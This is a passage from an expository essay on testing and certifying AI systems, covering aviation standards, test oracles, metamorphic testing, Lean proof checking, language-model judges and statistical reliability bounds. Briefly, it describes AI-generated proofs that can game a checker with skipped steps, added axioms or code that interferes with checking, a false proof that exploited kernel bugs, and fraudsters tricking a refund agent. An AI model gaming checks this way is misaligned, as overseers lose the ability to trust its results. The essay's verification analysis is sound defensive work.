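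Engineers can also generalise from a passed test to other inputs because they can read the code. The trip's code takes the same branch for every temperature above the limit, so a test at one such temperature is good evidence about the rest.

### Certifying a network that never varies

Aviation is a good test of how much determinism matters, because the machine-learning systems closest to approval there are deterministic. For example, developers of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image would freeze its weights before installing it in an aircraft, so it would always give the same answer for the same image. Most of the usual verification steps would still fail for such a network.

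The first difficulty is specifying what the system should do. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers infer machine-learned functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a runway, so developers use thousands of labelled images instead of a definition.

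Engineers also can't trace requirements to code, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage is almost meaningless, because the network performs much the same multiplications for every image. A few images may run every line of its code and reveal very little about how it will handle the next one. Engineers can sometimes prove narrow properties, such as that a slight change in brightness won't move the runway's estimated position by more than a certain distance. But without a mathematical definition of a runway, they can't prove that the network finds runways. Retraining can change every weight, so they can't retest only the part they meant to repair.

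A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, has worked on this since 2019. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) set out the committee's concerns about applying existing standards to machine learning. According to EUROCAE, the new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, went out for open consultation in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish it in June 2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described it as a draft in October 2026.

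According to the trade publication The Air Current, the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with the right answers attached. That excludes most current language models, which developers also train by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). As of mid-2025, EUROCAE planned a document for June 2027 on what reinforcement learning would require.

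Regulators are also proceeding in stages. A 2024 concept paper from the European regulator, EASA, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It also sets out a process called learning assurance, with checks on the data, the training and the finished model. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in 2024 that deals separately with systems that have stopped learning and those that keep learning in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify either kind with confidence.

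The standard-setters have started with the deterministic case and still find it difficult. They lack a specification and a way to generalise from tests, and using a fixed random seed would not provide either.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The last column of the trip's test table is a test oracle, a means of deciding whether a test's output is correct. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that testers often have no oracle, although they usually assume they do. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

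Weyuker described three kinds of non-testable program, all of them deterministic. The first kind is meant to find an answer that nobody knows, such as next week's weather. The second produces too much output for anyone to check. With the third, the tester has a mistaken idea of the right answer and so accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones.

The refund agent can have all three problems. Many of its tasks also have several acceptable outputs, and people may disagree about which those are, a problem that Weyuker's examples mostly lacked. Tan notes that for some requirements, competent experts may legitimately disagree on whether an output meets them. If a customer washed the coat before noticing the broken zip, two experienced clerks might decide differently, and a third couldn't settle which of them was right.

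A shop can respond by splitting the task into separate requirements. The sales record is a perfect oracle for "no refund exceeds the price that the customer paid", but there is no perfect oracle for "the reply is polite and helpful". The risk is that the shop tests only the requirements that have an oracle and treats the result as a measure of the whole job.

### Comparing one answer with another

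A tester who can't say what the right output is may still know how two outputs should be related. In 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs are related as they should be. For example, an angle and 180° minus that angle have the same sine. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can run the program on 37° and 143° and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

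For the refund agent, the tester can write one request in two ways:

- "My coat arrived yesterday with a broken zip. I'd like my money back."
- "I want to return the coat that came yesterday. The zip was already broken when I opened the parcel."

Both messages refer to the same order, so the agent should make the same decision each time. If it grants a refund in response to one message and refuses it in response to the other, at least one decision is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the returns policy. The wording of the replies doesn't have to match.

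Two matching decisions may both be wrong, and how often this happens depends on the kind of agent. Agent B decides correctly 80% of the time and its errors are random, so out of 100 pairs of decisions, about 64 are both right, 32 differ and 4 are both wrong. The test therefore exposes an error in about 32 of the 36 pairs that contain one. Agent A always mishandles gift cards, so it will refuse both versions of a gift-card request, and rewording the request exposes none of its errors.

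Other changes to the request can expose agent A's errors, because they test for more than consistency.

| Change to the request | Required effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Different wording | None |
| A different customer's name | None |
| Payment by gift card instead of bank card | None, if the policy treats them alike |
| A price of $90 instead of $180 | The refund halves |
| An unwanted coat that arrived 70 days ago instead of 50 | Approval becomes refusal, under a 60-day limit |

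An agent that refunded everyone in full would pass the first four tests and fail the last. The third test would catch agent A, but only if the tester had thought of gift cards. With this method, the tester has to think of the right comparison instead of knowing the right answer, which is easier but still takes knowledge of the business.

Random variation makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Agent B gives different decisions on 32% of pairs of identical messages, so one disagreement doesn't show that the wording mattered. To find out whether it did, the tester could run each version fifty times and compare the approval rates. The two versions must also mean the same thing. "The zip broke yesterday" could describe damage by the customer, so an agent that decided differently on that version might be right.

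### Accepting a proof from any source

Another approach is to verify each output instead of trying to show that the producer is reliable. Tan points out that a deterministic checker can decide whether something meets a formal specification, no matter how a person or machine produced it. Mathematical proof is the clearest example.

Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking such proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small part of the program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a fixed rule.

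Writing proofs in this form used to take enormous effort. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its system had generated 13 million lines in 11 days. A computer can check a proof of that length even though no one is going to read it all.

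The producer's variability does little harm here because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one valid proof 99.4% of the time.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, shows how mathematicians use such a check. The conjecture concerns the diameter of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the fewest edges that connect the two corners furthest apart. A cube has 3 dimensions, 6 sides and a diameter of 3.

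Warren Hirsch asked whether a polytope's diameter is ever greater than its number of sides minus its number of dimensions. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that slightly exceeds this limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in those two numbers, such as the number of sides squared times the number of dimensions, always limits the diameter. Kalai ran an online collaboration on this question in 2010, but it didn't find the answer (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

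Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, wrote that week in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the claim because it came with a Lean certificate. She added that, according to an AI model she asked, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could build such a shape in a computer and count its edges, so confidence in the result has to come from the proof.

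### What the checker guarantees and what people must read

Ordinary compilation in Lean isn't enough to verify an AI-generated proof. The proof can contain "sorry", which marks a skipped step, or add a convenient axiom. Code that runs during compilation could also interfere with the checking. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the comparator tool for high-risk cases.

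A person first states the theorem in a file that the AI can't change. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the result. It then runs the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, success guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check.

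People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

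People would notice that mistake because no one could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal definition of a polytope's graph left out some of the edges, routes through the graph would be longer, and a valid proof could establish a very large diameter for a polytope whose real diameter is small. To rely on the Hirsch result, someone has to read how the code defines a polytope, its sides, its edges, the diameter and a polynomial limit, but they don't have to read the proof.

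This can save a great deal of work. In an earlier release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader had twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. But the saving depends on how much of the relevant mathematics experts have already defined and checked in Lean's main library. The Xena post reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently requires more than 10,000 lines of additional code. For a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial, and the post's author had met no one who claimed to have checked them carefully.

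Readers also have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on four-dimensional spheres include a result that infinitely many exotic ones exist, but the Lean proof covers the existence of only one (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). One is enough to disprove the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but a reader who wants to use the stronger result needs other evidence.

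A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026). They also proved that no computer program can faithfully translate ambiguous mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often translations go wrong in practice. If the formal statement is right, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even when the written argument differs, but the mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps.

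The checker can have faults too. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker. It exploited a different bug in each, as Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers fixed the kernel within days. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, but that proof assumes the underlying set theory is consistent and doesn't cover compiler bugs. These risks are small compared with the risk of misreading a statement.

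Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have a more basic objection. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that formal verification of programs lacked any such process. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's release and calls the papers industrial pollution because they use up the limited attention of human mathematicians. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a certificate doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. But someone who only needs to know whether a result is true doesn't need that understanding, much as the shop can trust a correct total without following the addition. Their argument is stronger for the definitions, where human reading is still the main safeguard and attention is scarce.

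### Where checking is easier than producing

A proof is easy to check because it contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so the checker doesn't need to search for anything or wait for events. Other outputs are easier to check the more of their own evidence they contain.

Programmers can prove some programs correct, but they usually rely on tests, which are an imperfect oracle. Correct code may fail them, and faulty code may pass. For example, if an agent removed tax from every sale, the code would still pass tests that covered only gift cards, which aren't taxed when sold.

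SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of coding agents after its release in August 2024, contains 500 problems from real software projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. People had screened the problems to remove unfair ones. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

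OpenAI picked problems that models had failed, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Scores therefore understated what the best agents could do, and a developer who trained an agent to pass such tests would have rewarded lucky guesses about hidden details.

Mistaken rejections matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of all rejections. Suppose a set of tests rejects 5% of correct repairs and 60% of faulty ones. If 900 of an agent's 1,000 repairs are correct, the tests reject 45 correct repairs and 60 faulty ones. If 980 are correct, they reject 49 correct repairs and 12 faulty ones, so about four in five rejections are mistakes. A programmer who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore the test results.

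Tests that accept faulty work are a bigger problem when the agent can keep trying. If tests accept just 1% of faulty repairs, an agent that makes a hundred independent attempts at a problem it can't solve has a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Unlimited retries are safe with Lean's kernel because it almost never accepts an invalid proof, but with ordinary tests, each retry is another chance to find a faulty repair that the tests miss.

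For summaries, advice and plans, the advantage of checking over producing is much smaller.

| Output | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a long contract | Each sentence has support in the contract | Nothing important is missing |
| Advice on whether to stock a new coat | The sales figures it cites are right | The coat will sell |
| Plan for moving the warehouse | The dates and costs fit the limits | The plan will survive a late delivery |

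A reader can trace each sentence of a contract summary to its source in a few minutes. But the only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole contract, which takes about as long as writing the summary. Advice about the future contains no evidence of how things will turn out. A shop that buys coats on such advice has already paid for them by the time it finds out whether they sell, and one bad season doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

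Even so, people can often separate the parts of a job that are easy to check from the rest. Tan, for example, divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work. An AI wrote a program that defined the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established software without AI then calculated the stresses.

Those calculations divide the part into small cells, and engineers trust a result only if it settles on a stable value as the cells get smaller. The calculated stresses were favourable, but there was too little evidence that they had settled. The procedure, which Tan had fixed in advance, has a useful rule that missing evidence means "undecided", even when the results are favourable. It therefore sent the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. Tan designed and ran this single case himself, and he doesn't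 claim that it shows the wing part to be safe.

### Language models as judges

When no program can check an output and people are too slow or expensive, developers often ask a language model to judge it. The model receives the request, the reply and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It can assess things that ordinary tests can't, such as whether a reply answers the question. Developers also use models to review formal mathematics. The release with twelve formal statements listed them as "agent-reviewed".

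A judge of this kind is an oracle with its own error rate. In the best-known early measurement, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two chat replies was better in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. But the study measured preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer. JudgeBench, a 2024 test, used pairs in which one answer was objectively right and the other wrong. GPT-4o did little better than guessing, while o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, was right about 75% of the time.

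Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the numbers are weak evidence about the judges of late 2026, but the difference between the two tests still matters. On the harder test, the model that was better at solving problems was also much better at judging solutions, as one would expect if judging those answers took nearly as much skill as producing them.

A judge can also have a high agreement rate and still be useless. Suppose a clerk has checked 1,000 of the agent's replies and found 50 wrong. Judge X approves everything, so it agrees with the clerk on 95% of the replies but detects no errors. Judge Y rejects 40 of the 50 wrong replies, but also 60 of the 950 correct ones, so it agrees with the clerk on only 93%.

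| | Agreement with the clerk | Wrong replies caught | Correct replies rejected | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0 |
| Judge Y | 93% | 40 of 50 | 60 of 950 | 0.5 |

Judge X agrees with the clerk more often and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

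Judge Y approves 90% of replies and the clerk approves 95%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 85.5% of replies and both reject 0.5%, for a chance agreement of 86%. They actually agree on 93%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or 0.5. Judge X agrees with the clerk on 95% of replies, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is zero. The two middle columns are the most useful to the shop because they show how many errors would still reach customers and how many good replies the judge would delay.

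A judge may also make the same errors as the agent. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues (2025) on more than 350 language models, whose errors were substantially correlated. Among larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even across companies. If the agent misreads an ambiguous sentence in the returns policy, the judge may well misread it the same way and approve the reply. Tan concludes that someone has to measure how agreement between models relates to correctness.

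The shop can measure the judge's catch rate on replies that experienced clerks have already marked, and should repeat the measurement whenever the agent or the judge changes. Finding enough mistakes is difficult. If the agent mishandles 3 requests in 1,000, a clerk who marks 1,000 replies will find about three errors, and a judge that catches two of them could have almost any true catch rate.

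## Statistical evidence of reliability and its limits

An organisation that cannot check every output has to estimate a system's failure rate from a sample. Engineers developed a method for doing this with deterministic software decades before language models, and they also identified the method's limits.

### How a deterministic program can fail by chance

A deterministic program can be given a failure probability, even though it doesn't wear out. If it has a fault, it fails every time on the inputs that trigger the fault and never on the others. Butler and Finelli (1993) accept this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, but point out that the outside world supplies the inputs, partly by chance. As Rushby explains, failure is certain once the right circumstances occur, but those circumstances have a probability.

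Suppose the shop previously decided refunds with a fixed-rule program that returned only half the money to anyone who had paid with two cards. If 1 in 500 customers pays this way, the program's failure probability is 1 in 500. If the shop starts to advertise split payments and the share rises to 1 in 50, the failure probability rises tenfold, although the program hasn't changed.

When a system samples its outputs, results can vary by chance between runs on the same input as well as between inputs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use office software. On one of its tasks, an expense claim, a model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, from an identical starting state. Each request therefore has its own probability of failure, which for a deterministic program is always either 0 or 1. The system's overall failure probability is the average of these probabilities over real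 requests.

Agent A always fails on two of ten equally common kinds of request, and agent B fails 20% of the time on every kind. If a tester draws requests at random from real use and runs each one once, each test has a 20% chance of failing with either agent. The same statistics apply to both, so randomness in an agent's outputs doesn't in itself make its failure probability harder to measure.

### What a run of clean tests can show

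If a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a run to be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 3/n, because a system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

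The shop needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It gets 2,000 requests a day, so it can easily find enough to test, but somebody has to judge the results.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Days of the shop's requests | Clerk's time, at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.15 | 10 hours |
| Fails at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 100 hours |
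| Fails at most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 | 1,000 hours |
| Fails at most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 10,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one clerk more than five years. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, argues that near-perfect benchmark scores hide large differences in failure rates. In a million requests, a system that is 99.9% accurate fails about 1,000 times, and one that is 99.999% accurate fails about 10 times. Both would probably get full marks on a test of a hundred questions.

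A system that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. An agent that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and one that fails a tenth as often still has a 26% chance of at least one failure. A test with failures still provides evidence, but for a weaker claim. The limit becomes about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. If the shop's estimate of 3 in 1,000 came from three mistakes in 1,000 checked requests, the true figure could be as high as 7.8 in 1,000, or about 16 mishandled requests a day instead of six.

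### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target for failures that would bring down an aircraft, which Rushby explains using the lifetime of a fleet. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If the design has a hundred possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in that time, each may happen at most about once in a billion hours.

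By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli set a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
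|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Even if developers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, reaching the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 repairs, but each fault would have taken longer to appear than the one before, and the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

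Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so each input can be allowed only a tiny share of the hourly risk. If a system received just one input a month, and a computer could run each test in a tenth of a second, all the testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. Butler and Finelli warn that such systems usually take longer to run, and that judging an answer can take longer than producing it; both warnings apply to agents.

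In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing, reliability trends as faults are repaired, backup systems and good engineering practice could each support only limited claims about a system's reliability before it entered service. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the reliability required. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society should either go without systems that need such high reliability, accept them with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target.

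Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, mattered more than the number of tests. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Rushby considers testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a protection system that failed at most once in 10 million demands, and the design for a newer British reactor required at most one failure in a billion.

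Some engineers refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think such numbers encourage self-deception. Others argue that because testing is impossible, systems should be certified by approved methods of development. Littlewood and Strigini reply that neither group can settle which methods are better without asking how often the resulting systems fail, which is a question about probability. That seems right, even when nobody knows the failure rate to within a factor of a thousand.

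### New requests or repeated ones

With a language model, a tester also has to decide how often to run the same request. A budget of 100 runs could cover 100 requests once each or 20 requests five times each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the formula for comparing such plans. With n requests and T runs of each,

variance of the measured success rate = σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (n × T)

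Here σ_b² is the variance between requests, which is large if some are much harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same request. If the total number of runs, n × T, is fixed, the second term is the same for every plan. The first term shrinks as n grows, so the tester should use as many different requests as possible.

The results of agents A and B have the same total variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but all of it is between requests for agent A and between runs for agent B. The third agent has 78% of its variance between requests, the share that Sediqin and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest between runs. The square root of the formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one.

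| | 100 requests, once each | 20 requests, five times each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Agent B | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Mixed agent | 4.0 points | 8.1 points |

A tester learns nothing new by repeating a request to agent A, because the result never changes, whereas repeating a request to agent B is as informative as making a new one. Most real agents are closer to A in this respect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. A plan that repeated every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that used the budget on new items first.

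In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, making a model deterministic doesn't reduce the variance of its score. The model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one run per question, the variance is 1/4 per question, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from differences between runs. Averaging repeated runs can therefore remove up to two thirds of the variance. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

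Repeating tasks is worthwhile when a tester has run out of new requests or wants to compare two agents. If both agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out, and most of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many benchmarks. On a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models task by task and averaging over many runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

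*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run the researchers chose. Developers who run each task only once could therefore mistake noise for an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

Repeating some tasks also helps a tester judge how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, wanted an agent's average score over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, but had a budget for only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and repeated a random 220. When the two runs of a task rarely disagreed, they could infer that the runs they skipped would mostly agree too. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave a narrower confidence interval than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval covers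 only those 880 tasks, and an agent's score on new tasks is less certain.

The shop could sensibly spend most of the budget on new requests and a little on repeats. The repeats would show whether its agent is more like A or B.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 3/n rule applies only if a tester draws requests with the same probabilities as in real use. The easiest way is to pick them at random from recent traffic. The coverage tests in aircraft certification don't meet this condition, because engineers choose them to exercise particular parts of the code. They are good at exposing faults, but the share that pass isn't an estimate of reliability. The same is true of difficult cases that a manager has collected.

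The mix of requests in real use also changes. Suppose gift cards rise from 10% of requests to 30% after Christmas, while every other kind shrinks in proportion. Agent A, which fails on gift cards and partly returned sets, now fails on 38% of requests instead of 20%, while agent B still fails on 20%. A measured failure rate therefore remains more accurate after such a change if the errors are purely random.

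Someone trying to make the agent fail breaks the assumption that the test requests represent those it will later receive. A message that tricks the agent into paying a false claim may be so unusual that it would never appear among 3,000 ordinary requests. Testing the agent on those requests without finding a failure therefore puts no limit on the damage a fraudster could do. A trick that works once against a deterministic system will work every time until someone blocks it.

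If a trick works on only 1% of attempts against an agent with varying outputs, a fraudster who can try it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3/n rule rests on the same calculation. A fixed seed wouldn't prevent this, since changing a word in the message amounts to a new draw. The shop would do better to limit the number of attempts and to pay testers to attack the agent before fraudsters do. If the testers find no trick, that is some evidence of security, but it doesn't give a probability of failure.

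### Mistakes that the tester misses

The 3/n rule also assumes that the oracle recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share c, clean tests limit the failures that it would have noticed, and the bound on all failures becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × c)

Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 39% of silent defects. If every failure were silent and a reviewer caught them at that rate, 3,000 tests in which the reviewer found no failures would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 390. If the reviewer always misses one type of error, no number of tests will reveal it.

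Better oracles cost money. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at $5 and a language model's at a cent or less, so 3,000 verdicts would cost $15,000 from people or at most $30 from a model. The model's verdicts can vary from run to run, and it will reject some correct work, so it would hardly ever accept all 3,000 outputs.

The shop could have a clerk check only the replies that the automated judge flags. The judge in the earlier example caught 40 of 50 wrong replies and rejected about 6% of correct ones. In 3,000 tests of a very good agent, it would flag roughly 190 replies, which a clerk could check in a little over six hours. If the clerk found no real mistakes among them, the shop could claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 800. This figure assumes that the judge catches 80% of wrong replies, an estimate based on only 50 wrong replies.

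### Tests that pass or fail together

Independence means that the result of one test doesn't change the chances for the next. In practice, failures often cluster. Rough weather can strain an aircraft's control system for many minutes, and an error that corrupts a program's memory can cause several others. An outdated policy document could make the shop's agent get a whole afternoon's refunds wrong, and a sample from the morning wouldn't show the problem.

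Related test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, could triple the standard error, which makes a sample about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. If that applied to the shop's 3,000 clean requests, they would count as roughly 330 and support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 110.

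An assessor may suspect that tests are related without knowing how. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to include that doubt in the calculation. Bayesian inference starts with degrees of belief about the failure probability and updates them with test results. Nobody can justify a precise degree of belief for every possible value, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs, such as 75% confidence that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

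In one model of repeated testing, a system fails any given test with probability x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of passing all of them is 1 − x, however many there are. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 100 would have a 99% chance of passing a million such tests.

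Even a slight suspicion that failures cluster can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor began with a 0.35% suspicion that failures cluster, that upper limit rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times worse.

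A long run of tests without a failure rules out some explanations but not others. A system that failed on average once in 1,000 independent tests would have practically no chance of passing 100,000 in a row. But if all the tests were bound to pass together, perhaps because they were too easy or the oracle that judges the results was broken, a clean run would be no surprise. This explanation becomes relatively more likely as clean tests accumulate, so the assessor's confidence in the system rises at first, peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

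Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also pass any number of tests. If an assessor initially assigns a 70% probability to a reactor's protection system being faultless and 5% to clustering, confidence in its reliability can't fall below 70% and approaches 93% as clean tests accumulate. A small program with a precise specification could plausibly be faultless, but nobody could reasonably believe that of a language model answering customers, so this argument doesn't apply to the shop's agent.

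These results are worst cases by design. The method places the assessor's doubt wherever it reduces confidence the most, and nobody seriously expects all refund requests to succeed or fail together. The results are more useful for deciding what to do next than for estimating reliability. After a long run without failures, more tests may be less useful than investigating why there have been none. Salako and Zhao found that a few failures could eventually lead to more confidence than none, because they prove that the tests can detect failures. A shop could get part of this benefit by adding replies with known mistakes to the test and confirming that the oracle rejects them.

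Doubts about the starting beliefs also increase the number of tests needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many independent tests a system must pass before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure, while one who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges, and assumes the worst within them, needs 46,861.

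### Updates that cancel the evidence

Evidence about one version of a system doesn't automatically apply to the next. This is also true of conventional software, but engineers can often show that a small code change doesn't affect most functions. A customer who uses a supplier's language model usually can't show this for a new version. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model in their first paper can't represent such updates.

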